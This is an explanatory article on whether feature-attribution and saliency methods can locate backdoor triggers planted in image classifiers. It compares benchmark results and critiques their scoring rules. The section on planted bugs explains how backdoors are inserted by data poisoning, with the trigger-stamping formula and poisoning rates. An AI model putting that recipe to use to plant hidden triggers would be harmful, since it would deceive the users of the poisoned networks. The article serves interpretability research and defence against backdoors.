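# Why feature attribution and saliency methods often fail to locate known bugs in trained networks

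## What are attribution maps and planted bugs?

An attribution method, or saliency method, scores how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. For a photograph, the parts are pixels or clusters of pixels, and their scores, usually shown as a heat map, make up an attribution map or saliency map. Researchers often recommend these maps for finding bugs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) mentions a dataset in which a patient's ID number happened to correlate with the label. Hardly anyone would find that fault by reading the raw data and predictions, but an explanation that ranked "patient ID" near the top would reveal it.

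To test whether maps work this way, researchers plant a bug in a network, so that they know what the maps should show, and then check whether the maps show it. Often they do not, although results vary between experiments.

### The classifier and the map

Most of these experiments use image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and pick a label from a fixed list. The usual dataset, ImageNet, has 1,000 labels and more than a million training photographs. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, describe the standard convolutional design. Each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer below and sets every negative response to zero, an operation with the name ReLU. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. At the top the network has one raw score per class, the logit, written fₖ(x) for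 class k and input x. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ(x) = exp fₖ(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x)

An explanation can start from a class's logit or its probability. The choice matters because the probability can rise when only the logits of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated pictures typical of a class. Below, f(x) without a subscript is whichever output the user wants to explain.

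Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give the formal definition. An attribution method is a function E that takes an input x with d parts, a model F and one chosen output Fₖ(x), and returns d numbers:

E(F, x, Fₖ(x)) = (φ₁, …, φ_d)

A single photograph can therefore have many maps, one for each class the user might ask about. "Why tench?" and "why harvester?" require separate computations. Each map is also computed for a particular input, so no map describes the network as a whole.

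Some methods also need a reference input r, which represents an "empty" input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies this on the grounds that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For object recognition, the paper suggests a black image.

### Formulas for the scores

The formulas are easier to compare on a toy model with two pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this model to show that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The model multiplies its pixels, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, so the input (1, 1) gives an output of 1.

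Gradient-based methods start from derivatives. The oldest of them for deep image classifiers, the input gradient of Simonyan and colleagues, is

φᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

A pixel gets a high score if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. The method relies on the network behaving roughly like a linear model near any given photograph, with the derivatives as that model's weights. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in magnitude. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. In the toy model, both pixels score 1.

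Gradient times input, which Adebayo and colleagues credit to work by Shrikumar and others in 2016, multiplies the derivative by the pixel's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model, weight times value is exactly how much a pixel adds to the output, and the method applies the same idea to networks. In the toy example, the two pixels again score 1 each, so the scores sum to 2 although the output is only 1.

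Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, makes the sum come out right. It moves in a straight line from the reference input to the photograph and accumulates the derivative on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

As the photograph fades in from black, each pixel gets credit for the changes it causes in the output. The scores satisfy Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(r), a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. With r = (0, 0), the derivative for either toy pixel at step α is α, so each pixel gets ½. With r = (1, 0), only the second pixel changes along the path, so the scores are (0, 1). Both sets of scores are correct relative to their reference input.

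Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. When a gradient R travels back through a ReLU unit, the ordinary rule lets it through only if the unit's forward input z was positive. An older technique by Zeiler and Fergus, the deconvolutional network, lets it through only if R itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, impose both conditions:

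R(below) = R(above) · 1[z > 0] · 1[R(above) > 0]

where 1[·] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. The map thus keeps only the routes through neurons that push the chosen output up. Strictly speaking the result is no longer a derivative, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out, but it usually counts among the gradient-based methods.

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works at an inner layer. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of feature maps A₁, A₂, …, small grids that record where in the image each learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over all Z positions p of a grid to get one weight per feature map, and then add up the weighted grids:

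αₘ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₘ(p)

L(p) = ReLU( Σₘ αₘ Aₘ(p) )

The map highlights a region if it contains patterns that count in favour of the class. The ReLU removes regions with a negative total because these probably belong to other classes. For the VGG network, the grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 × 16 block of pixels in a photograph of the usual 224 × 224 size. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiply the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation to recover fine detail, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM.

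Perturbation methods need no derivatives. They hide or replace parts of the input, run the network again and record what happens to the output, so they also work on a model whose inner workings the user cannot inspect. Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and noted the probability of the correct class at each position. As a formula, the score of a patch p is

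φ(p) = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

and a patch matters if the output drops without it. In one of their photographs, a Pomeranian with a ball, a square over the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most likely label for the picture. For the toy model, with zero as the covering value, each pixel scores 1, since the product vanishes if either pixel does.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), from Ribeiro and colleagues, covers many parts at once. It first cuts the photograph into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. A string z of ones and zeros then says which superpixels stay and which turn grey. The program draws many such strings at random, runs the network on each altered photograph x(z), and fits a linear model g(z) = w·z to the outputs by minimising

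Σ π(z) · ( f(x(z)) − g(z) )²

under a limit on the number of non-zero weights. The factor π(z) shrinks as the altered photograph gets further from the original. The weight of a superpixel is its score, and it approximates how much the presence of that superpixel raises the output among lightly altered copies. For a sense of scale, Adebayo and colleagues cut each image into 50 segments and used 1,000 altered copies.

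Shapley-based methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factorials make this an average over all orders in which the features could arrive, and a feature's score is the change that it causes, on average, at the moment of its arrival. In the toy model with zero as the reference, a pixel that arrives first adds nothing and a pixel that arrives second adds 1, so each gets ½.

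Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that within a broad class of additive methods, Shapley values are the only scores with three properties: they account for the whole output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. The theorem doesn't specify what "absent" means. A program may replace an absent feature with a reference value or average over other data, and the scores depend on that choice.

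Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ᵈ subsets of features, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP approximates the values from a sample of subsets. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with a particular set of weights and no penalty for complexity.

### Planted bugs and trigger masks

Nobody has the correct attribution map for an ordinary prediction, so it is hard to tell whether a surprising map is wrong. Suppose that a map for a photograph of a butterfly highlights both the insect and the leaf under it. The method may be at fault, or the network may really use leaves to recognise butterflies, in which case the map is right. Sundararajan and colleagues had such a picture and reported that none of the empirical checks they could think of could distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the attribution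 method. Altering the highlighted pixels and seeing the output drop does not settle the matter, since the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data, and that alone could cause the drop.

A planted bug supplies one, or something close to it. Adebayo and colleagues define a bug as any contamination in training or prediction that leads a model to wrong outputs or to associations that cause errors. Their examples include wrong training labels, accidentally reset weights and spurious signals, which are features that go with a label in the training data but have no real connection to it. To test attribution maps, researchers most often plant a backdoor, or trojan, which is an association between a particular feature, called the trigger, and a wrong label, called the target class.

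Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, give the example that will serve from here on. Their network recognises ordinary objects as well as any other, but a yellow square in the corner turns any photograph into "tench", a freshwater fish. The standard way to build such a network is data poisoning, which means altering some of the training examples or their labels. The person who plants the backdoor takes a training photograph x and stamps the trigger onto it:

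x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·Δ

Here x′ is the stamped photograph, Δ holds the trigger's pattern (in this case yellow), and M is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry per pixel. Where M is 0 the photograph is unchanged, and where M is 1 the pattern replaces it. A value of 0.5 gives an even blend. For a yellow square in the corner, M is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. The stamped photograph goes into the training set with the label "tench", along with a much larger number of untouched photographs with their true labels. Training then proceeds as usual.

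One can also plant a backdoor in other ways, for example by shaping the trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons, but Lin and colleagues prefer poisoning because it lets them choose the pattern freely. They then check how often stamped photographs are classified as the target class and how often clean photographs still get the right label. Both rates have to be high for the backdoor to be useful in a test.

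The grid M is also the trigger mask, which records which pixels belong to the trigger. A photograph of a harvester and its stamped copy differ only inside the mask, yet the network labels one "harvester" and the other "tench", so whatever caused the change must lie inside the mask. This conclusion doesn't depend on human judgement about what a network ought to look at. However, the network may have learned to respond to only part of the masked area, such as its sharp border. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, blurred the edges of their triggers to stop a network from learning to rely on the border.

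### Kinds of trigger

Casper and colleagues planted twelve backdoors with very different triggers in a network for ImageNet photographs, partly to test 16 attribution methods. Four of the triggers were patches, small pictures like the yellow square that the researchers pasted into photographs. One was a smiley emoji meant to make the network answer "bullfrog". Each patch measured 64 × 64 pixels, about 8 per cent of the image, and went into one in every 3,000 photographs, or about 430 of the 1.3 million in the training set. The researchers put it in a random place each time, changed its colours at random and added some noise.

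Four more were style triggers. An algorithm redraws the whole photograph in the texture of another picture, and that texture triggers the wrong label. For example, the network labels anything that looks made of elephant skin "ice cream". The remaining four were natural-feature triggers, and for these the researchers altered no pixels. They used an existing detector to find training photographs that already contained, for example, a fork, and relabelled some of them "cicada". About one photograph in 1,500 got a false label for each natural-feature trigger. Casper and colleagues think these may be the most realistic of the three kinds, since a network trained on ImageNet learns the link between forks and food in much the same way.

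Some backdoors worked more reliably than others. On new photographs, the patch triggers produced the target class 92 to 98 per cent of the time, the style triggers 82 to 100 per cent, and the natural-feature triggers only 31 to 43 per cent. The network's accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Whether an attribution test has a usable mask depends on the type of trigger. A patch has a known mask because the formula that stamps it onto the image specifies its location. An object such as a fork also has a definite location in the photograph, but somebody has to outline it. A style covers the whole image, so its mask would include every pixel and couldn't be used to distinguish good attribution maps from bad ones.

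Triggers also differ in scope. The yellow square is universal, so it works on any photograph. A class-universal trigger works only on images of one source class. In Casper and colleagues' collection, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan" but is meant to have no effect on photographs of anything else. To teach the network this restriction, they matched every starred, mislabeled wallet with a starred photograph from another class that kept its original label. Otherwise the network could have learned to label any photograph with a star "orangutan". Since this backdoor depends on both the wallet and the star, a correct map should arguably mark both, even though the mask covers only the star. Half of the patch and style triggers were class-universal, and all the natural-feature triggers were universal.

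### Locating, noticing and discovering

People who say that attribution maps can "find bugs" may mean any of three tasks, which differ in what the user has in hand.

To locate a trigger, the user needs an input that contains it. Suppose she has the network and a photograph of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner, which the network labels "tench". She computes the map for "tench". If the method works, the square will be bright and the harvester and hay will be dark. In an experiment, the researchers also have the trigger mask, so they can measure how well the map matches it. This setup gives the user a lot of help, because she already has an example of the failure and can see the yellow square without a map.

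Noticing a bug means judging, yes or no, whether something is wrong with the network as a whole. The user has the network and a batch of photographs, each with its predicted label and attribution map, but no information about whether anything is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues gave this task to 54 people, who played quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They looked at photographs, predictions and maps for four dog breeds at a time and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. A tester who rejects the tench network has noticed the bug, even if she does not know that yellow squares cause it. If the batch includes stamped photographs, a harvester labelled "tench" is enough to reveal a problem, and the maps may add nothing. Without stamped photographs, the predictions look normal and only the maps could reveal a problem.

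In discovery, the user has to describe or picture a trigger she has never seen. She has the network and a supply of ordinary photographs, none with a yellow square, and perhaps a hint, such as that the class "tench" is suspect. Attribution maps alone cannot reveal the trigger, because they score only the parts of a given input, and none of her photographs contains the square. Casper and colleagues make the same point about every tool that relies on a dataset, which can reveal a trigger only if the dataset already contains it. The user can wait until a photograph with the square turns up, and then she only has to locate the trigger in it. Or she can use feature synthesis, which builds new inputs that drive the network towards "tench" and needs no example of the bug. Either way, she can test a suspected trigger by intervention, pasting a yellow square onto new photographs and checking whether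 the network classifies them as "tench".

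## Can attribution maps point to a trigger that is in the image?

Locating a trigger should be the easiest of the three tasks, because the user already has a photograph that contains it. Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on such photographs and measured how closely each map matched the trigger mask. Only occlusion, which slides a covering square across the photograph, consistently did better than an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network.

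### The set-up

The main network was a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional classifier for ImageNet photographs. Casper and colleagues planted their twelve backdoors by training it for two more passes over a poisoned training set. For the attribution test, they used only the four patch triggers, the 64 × 64 pictures with a known mask.

The other two patch triggers were a clownfish, which produced the label "albatross", and a strawberry, which made the network label red wolves "goose". All four triggers worked at least 92 per cent of the time. The researchers also planted them in a VGG-19, an older design with 19 layers, and ran the whole test on both networks.

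They pasted triggers into 100 photographs, none of which showed the target class, and computed a map for each with every method. They used off-the-shelf implementations from Captum, a public library of attribution methods. In their appendix, they count 16 methods, ten that use gradients and six that use perturbations, but list only 15. The missing one, DeepLIFT SHAP, appears in the plot labels.

About half of the methods are ones whose formulas appeared above. "Saliency" is Captum's name for the input gradient, and "deconvolution" is the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus. The others work as follows:

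- DeepLIFT compares each neuron's response to the photograph with its response to a reference input, and passes the differences back through the layers to the pixels. DeepLIFT SHAP averages the result over several reference inputs.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.
- GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients at random points between the photograph and randomly chosen reference inputs.
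- Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with a reference value. Feature permutation replaces it with the same feature from another photograph.
- Shapley value sampling estimates Shapley values from a random selection of the orders in which features could arrive.

The attribution maps had values between −1 and 1. The score was the Pearson correlation between the map and the trigger mask, pixel by pixel. If aᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, mᵢ is the mask's value, and ā and m̄ are their averages over the photograph, then

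r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (mᵢ − m̄)² )

A map that reproduces the mask scores 1. A map with the same average value inside and outside the patch scores 0, and one with a lower average inside scores below 0. Multiplying all of a map's values by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so overall brightness doesn't affect the score.

### Results method by method

Casper and colleagues report that occlusion consistently beat the edge detector and that five other methods beat it on average, by relatively modest margins. They plot the correlations but don't report the averages as numbers.

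| Method | Type | Compared with the edge detector |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Perturbation | Consistently better |
| Feature ablation | Perturbation | Modestly better on average |
| Feature permutation | Perturbation | Modestly better on average |
| LIME | Perturbation | Modestly better on average |
| Shapley value sampling | Perturbation | Modestly better on average |
| Saliency (input gradient) | Gradient | Modestly better on average |
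| Kernel SHAP | Perturbation | Not better on average |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | Not better on average |
| Gradient times input | Gradient | Not better on average |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient | Not better on average |
| Deconvolution | Gradient | Not better on average |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Gradient | Not better on average |
| DeepLIFT | Gradient | Not better on average |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | Gradient | Not better on average |
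| GradientSHAP | Gradient | Not better on average |
| LRP | Gradient | Not better on average |

Five of the six perturbation methods are in the upper part of the table, but only one of the ten gradient-based methods is, and it is the oldest and simplest. The 16 methods did not include plain Grad-CAM.

Occlusion ranks first in both the preprint and the published version of the paper, but the middle of the ranking is less certain. In the preprint, Casper and colleagues single out GradientSHAP as slightly better than the edge detector on average, while in the published version they name five other methods instead.

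The paper also includes some sample maps. Casper and colleagues warn that they cut off all values above 1 after rescaling these maps, so two regions can look equally bright even when one had a much higher score.

### Why an edge detector is a telling opponent

An edge detector uses only the photograph. Given the harvester with a yellow square in its corner, it would draw the same map for the backdoored network as for a clean one, and the same map for "tench" as for "harvester". If it marks the square, it does so because the square has a visible border. An attribution method can also use the network, including whatever makes the square decide the label. If its map still matches the mask no better than the edge detector's map does, then by this score, using the network has not helped the user locate the square.

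The edge detector does well on a detailed strawberry patch against a plain background, because most of the edges lie inside the patch, but poorly on a smooth patch in a crowded street scene. An attribution method that had picked up the backdoor should do well on both, so it should clearly beat the edge detector over 100 varied photographs. Casper and colleagues say on their project page that the edge detector is not a hard baseline to beat, but that a method that loses to it may still be useful.

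### What the correlation rewards

The comparison also depends on whether correlation is a sensible way to score a map. Suppose a map highlights only a clean outline of the patch, four pixels thick and just inside its border. Anyone who saw this map would know where the trigger was.

The patch has 64² = 4,096 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, so it fills a share p = 8.2 per cent. The outline has 64² − 56² = 960 pixels, a share q = 1.9 per cent. For a map of zeros and ones whose marked pixels all lie inside the patch, the formula for the correlation simplifies to

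r = √( q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ) = √( (0.0191 × 0.918) / (0.0816 × 0.981) ) ≈ 0.47

So a map that locates the trigger perfectly gets less than half of the maximum score, because it leaves the inside of the square empty. The same arithmetic gives the scores of some other imaginary maps:

| What the map marks | Correlation with the mask |
|---|---|
| The whole patch | 1.00 |
| A 32 × 32 block inside the patch | 0.48 |
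| A 4-pixel outline of the patch | 0.47 |
| A 128 × 128 block that contains the patch | 0.43 |
| A 1-pixel outline of the patch | 0.24 |
| A 4-pixel outline and a tenth of all pixels outside the patch | 0.12 |
| The whole patch, half of its pixels at +1 and half at −1 | 0.00 |

Correlation favours maps that fill in regions over maps that trace lines or scatter points. Occlusion covers whole blocks of pixels and LIME can score whole superpixels, so both tend to produce filled regions, which may explain some of their advantage over the gradient-based methods. It can't explain all of occlusion's success, because a filled region in the wrong place would score below zero. The edge detector also draws outlines and is subject to the same bias, so the bias can't explain why a gradient-based map that resembles a line drawing would score lower than the edge detector.

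The last row of the table points to a more serious problem. A trigger's pixels can all matter a lot but have scores of opposite signs, which cancel out in the correlation. A user would see a square of intense speckle on a dark background, but the map would score zero. Captum returns absolute values for the input gradient by default, but signed scores for most of the other gradient-based methods. This may partly explain why the simplest gradient-based method did better than its more elaborate successors. Scoring all the maps again with absolute values would settle the question. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) warns that researchers can distort such comparisons by how they process a map after computing it and by which output they choose to explain.

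The mask is debatable for the two class-universal triggers, because it leaves out the object that the trigger needs. If a wallet fills 30 per cent of the photograph and the map marks the wallet and the green star equally, the map's correlation with the mask is only 0.38.

### A milder reading

Casper and colleagues conclude that attribution methods "struggle" with debugging and report few signs of success. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), who updated *Auditing Visualizations* after the experiment came out, describe the results more favorably. They write that most of the methods could approximately locate the trigger, although they failed to beat a simple baseline.

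The two summaries differ partly because they describe different versions of the experiment. Denain and Steinhardt cite the first version, in which the researchers measured the average absolute difference between the map and the mask, where lower was better, rather than the correlation. They compared the methods with a blank map of zeros as well as with the edge detector. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but only one of the 16 consistently beat the blank map, so the "simple baseline" is probably the blank map.

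An attribution map can locate the trigger and still score worse than a blank map on this measure, because the patch is small. The blank map is wrong only on the 8.2 per cent of pixels in the patch, so its average error is 0.082. A map that fills in the patch perfectly but averages 0.1 over the rest of the photograph has a larger error, 0.092, even though it shows the trigger as a bright square on a dim background.

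The same measure also makes the edge detector too easy to beat. A map that marks a tenth of all pixels at random, as an edge detector might on a busy photograph, has an average error of 0.165, twice that of the blank map. Any method whose maps are mostly dark will therefore beat the edge detector, whether or not it has found the trigger. The first version's results give little support to the claim that most methods roughly located the trigger. Correlation doesn't reward a map for being dark, and by that measure ten of the 16 methods were no better than the edge detector on average.

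Neither measure shows how a person would interpret the maps. The researchers recruited 1,000 people for the half of their paper on feature synthesis, but scored the attribution maps only by formula. Some of the maps that scored badly might still have led a viewer to the smiley.

### How much the failures prove

Casper and colleagues call their benchmark one perspective on the usefulness of interpretability tools and say it's unclear how far a failure on it counts as strong evidence against a tool. Their triggers do not cover every kind of feature that can make a network fail. Occlusion is well suited to a single compact square that decides the label, but they do not expect it to find every kind of bug, since it is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features that act together.

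They also point out that planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and label, so real bugs may be much harder to find. This makes the result look worse for attribution methods, because a patch that produces "bullfrog" 96 per cent of the time should stand out more in a map than a weak association the network learned from ordinary photographs.

In an interview with Filan (2023), Casper raised a more basic objection to debugging with these methods, which would apply even if they had passed the test. A map can reveal a bug only if the user's data already contains an example of it, so the user could study the data directly. Casper thought this would probably be simpler and better for triggers as obvious as those in his experiment. Filan agreed that attribution was a strange way to look for backdoors, but still found it embarrassing that the methods could not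 pick out a cartoon smiley face. Casper added that researchers who test attribution methods this way find more failures than successes, despite the great amount of work in the field.

The objection is weaker when the trigger looks like a normal part of the scene than when it is easy to see, like the yellow square. Suppose a photograph of a laid table gets the label "cicada". The user sees a fork, a plate, a glass and a tablecloth, and can't tell which of them caused the label. She could collect more photographs with the same wrong label and look for what they share. But the fork trigger worked only 31 per cent of the time, so many photographs with forks would have normal labels, and a map that singled out the fork could save her a lot of work. The attribution test left out natural-feature triggers like this one, so it doesn't show whether maps help where they would be most useful.

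To be fair to attribution methods, Casper also wanted to judge them on other purposes. They might help a court decide who is accountable for a decision, for example by showing whether a hiring system relied on an applicant's race. Filan found the argument for this legal use somewhat tenuous. The objection about data doesn't apply here, though, because the court is examining one decision about one person and already has the input.

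### Later work on the same question

Researchers have since followed up on parts of the experiment, but they have not rerun the same 16 methods on the same network. Yang and colleagues also use backdoors to test attribution methods, but with their own networks, several ways of planting the backdoor and a different score. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reused the backdoored ResNet-50 in a contest to discover triggers, building on the feature-synthesis half of the original paper.

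TrojAI, a United States government research programme on detecting backdoors, used attribution for a different task, which was to judge whether a network had a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Its researchers did this using maps computed for clean and backdoored networks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.99 for networks that detect malicious PDF files. At 0.99, a randomly chosen backdoored network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 99 per cent of the time. The researchers caution that the approach may not carry over to networks that find or outline objects in images, because triggers there usually leave no clear anomaly in the maps.

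## Why do other trigger tests give different verdicts?

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from how researchers turn an attribution map into a score. Occlusion located triggers better than any other method in the test by Casper and colleagues, but it came last of seven in an earlier test by Lin and colleagues, which used the same type of network and also placed patches of almost the same size at random. On one set of networks, LIME ranked close to last under one scoring rule and first under another.

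### Seven methods on 36 networks

Lin and colleagues planted backdoors in three designs of ImageNet classifier: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and the older, less accurate AlexNet. Half of their 36 networks had a single trigger, a greyscale square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide. The other half had eight triggers each, one per target class, and these triggers differed in texture, colour or shape. For each kind of trigger, the researchers trained one network with the trigger always in the bottom right corner and another with it in random places. They then stamped triggers on a sample of 100 photographs and computed saliency maps for those that fooled the network.

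To score a map, they ran an edge detector over the map itself and drew the smallest rectangle that contained all the edges. They compared this rectangle, B′, with the rectangle B around the real trigger. Their main measure is intersection over union, or overlap:

IoU = area(B ∩ B′) / area(B ∪ B′)

It equals 1 if the rectangles coincide and 0 if they do not touch.

For the other two measures, the researchers first fill B′ with pixels from the clean photograph x, which gives a repaired photograph x̂. The recovering rate is the share of repaired photographs that the network labels correctly. The recovering difference is the average of ‖x − x̂‖₀ / ‖x‖₀, where ‖·‖₀ counts non-zero entries. It measures how much of the photograph is still altered after the repair, so lower is better. If a map leads to a rectangle around the lower half of the yellow square, the overlap is 0.5 and the upper half of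 the square remains after the repair. If that half still makes the network answer "tench", the photograph counts as a failure in the recovering rate.

Averages over all 36 networks put the methods in a different order for each measure:

| Method | Mean overlap | Networks where it had the best overlap | Mean recovering rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 11 | 0.70 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 4 | 0.68 |
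| Input gradient | 0.44 | 6 | 0.76 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 10 | 0.72 |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 2 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 2 | 0.64 |

(Occlusion and feature ablation tied on one network, which counts for both.)

Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that only one of the seven methods, by which they mean LIME, can uncover the entire trigger. The overlap scores don't support this. LIME had the second-lowest average, scored best on only two networks, and never averaged above 0.70 on any network. No method won overall, as the researchers say when they discuss these scores. They also report that LIME's rectangle often matched the trigger exactly, but it must have missed badly on many other photographs to average so low.

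The claim fits the recovering rate better. LIME had the best rate, or tied for it, on 22 of the 36 networks, and its rate was at least 0.96 on 16 of the 18 networks with eight triggers. But this measure doesn't penalize rectangles that are too large. A rectangle around the whole photograph would restore every pixel and also get a perfect recovering difference. For triggers of different shapes in the corner of a ResNet-50 image, LIME had a recovering rate of 1.00 but an overlap of 0.17. If a rectangle with that overlap contains the whole trigger, it must be about six times as large as the trigger. Similarly, Grad-CAM had a recovering rate of 1.00 and an overlap of 0.16 on a ResNet-50 with a 20 × 20 square in the corner.

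Overlap has the opposite fault, because one stray dot can give a good map a low score. Suppose a map fills in a 20 × 20 trigger perfectly but also has a bright dot 100 pixels above and 100 pixels to the left of it. The rectangle has to include the dot, so it grows to about 120 × 120 pixels. The overlap then falls to 400/14,400, or 0.03, even though a person would still see the trigger at once.

Occlusion's results depended heavily on the trigger's position. With a 60 × 60 square in the corner, occlusion had the best overlap of all methods on VGG-16, 0.54. When the square appeared in random places, its overlap was 0.10 and its recovering rate 0.09, while Guided Grad-CAM reached 0.70 and 0.91. Across all networks, occlusion averaged 0.55 for corner triggers and 0.34 for random ones, and nine of its ten wins came with corner triggers. Guided Grad-CAM averaged about 0.52 in both cases. Lin and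 colleagues attribute the difference to occlusion's covering window, which moves in fixed steps and therefore fits some positions better than others. A benchmark would have favoured occlusion if it used only corner triggers, and Guided Grad-CAM if it used only random positions.

A few of the 36 results are probably based on very few photographs. With differently shaped triggers in random places, all seven recovering rates for VGG-16 are multiples of one quarter, and all seven for ResNet-50 are multiples of one seventh. This would be unlikely if the rates had been calculated from dozens of photographs. Guided backpropagation's highest overlap, 0.75, comes from that VGG-16 network.

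### The same networks under another scoring rule

Ya, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, tested how much the scoring procedure matters. They trained eight ResNet-18 networks with backdoors, four on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and four on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. The trigger was a small square or a pattern like a compass, either in the corner or in random places. They applied the same seven methods as Lin and colleagues and scored them first by the original procedure and then by a version with three changes:

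- They took absolute values for all gradient-based methods, whereas the original procedure did so only for some.
- They marked the M highest-scoring pixels of each map, where M is the number of pixels in the trigger. The original procedure marked every pixel above a fixed threshold.
- They measured the overlap between these pixels and the trigger directly, without a rectangle.

LIME's overlap for a white square in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs rose from 0.002 to 0.979. The average ranks, where 1 is best, changed as follows:

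| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, changed | GTSRB, original | GTSRB, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Input gradient | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |

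According to Ya and colleagues, the threshold had the largest effect. A fixed threshold may select a few pixels from one map and half the photograph from another, so the score depends partly on how bright a method's maps usually are.

They consider their version more faithful because it ranks the methods similarly on both datasets. But a consistent ranking can still be biased, for example in favour of methods that fill in whole regions. The new rule also gives every method the size of the trigger, which someone investigating a real failure wouldn't know. This makes the comparison fairer, but it probably makes all the methods look more useful than they would be in practice.

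The guided backpropagation results may reflect a software fault. Under the changed rule, guided backpropagation and the input gradient have the same overlap to three decimal places on all eight networks. Two different backward passes should almost never agree that closely, so the extra condition in guided backpropagation may never have taken effect. If so, the ranks reported for guided backpropagation in this experiment can't be used to judge the method.

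### Replacing the highest-scoring pixels

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, BackX, around four requirements for a fair test. The test must leave the network unchanged, which rules out the common practice of deleting the highlighted pixels and retraining. Its inputs must resemble the training data, which rules out blanking those pixels. It must have a right answer that researchers can verify, and its score must change when the attribution does.

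A backdoored network makes it possible to meet these requirements, because every stamped photograph has a clean copy. The researchers rank the pixels of the stamped photograph by their scores in the map, replace the top k per cent with the corresponding clean pixels, and check whether the network still predicts the target class. The result is a curve:

A(k) = share of stamped photographs still labelled as the target class after the replacement

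A(k) falls sooner when the map is better. For example, a 40 × 40 yellow square takes up 3.2 per cent of a 224 × 224 photograph. If a map ranks all the square's pixels first, the whole square is gone at k = 3.2, whereas a random ranking would have removed only about 3 per cent of it. The procedure resembles the recovering rate, but it lets every method replace the same number of pixels, so a method gains nothing by marking a huge region. It also doesn't use a rectangle, which a stray speck could enlarge.

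Yang and colleagues applied this test to nine attribution methods. Methods that use gradients at the input, or accumulate them along a path as integrated gradients does, usually did better than Grad-CAM. Some triggers were visible to a person and others were practically invisible, but the more visible ones were not easier to locate. This makes sense if a map depends on how the network uses a feature rather than on how much the feature stands out to a human. Results for bright patches may therefore not be too optimistic just because of the brightness.

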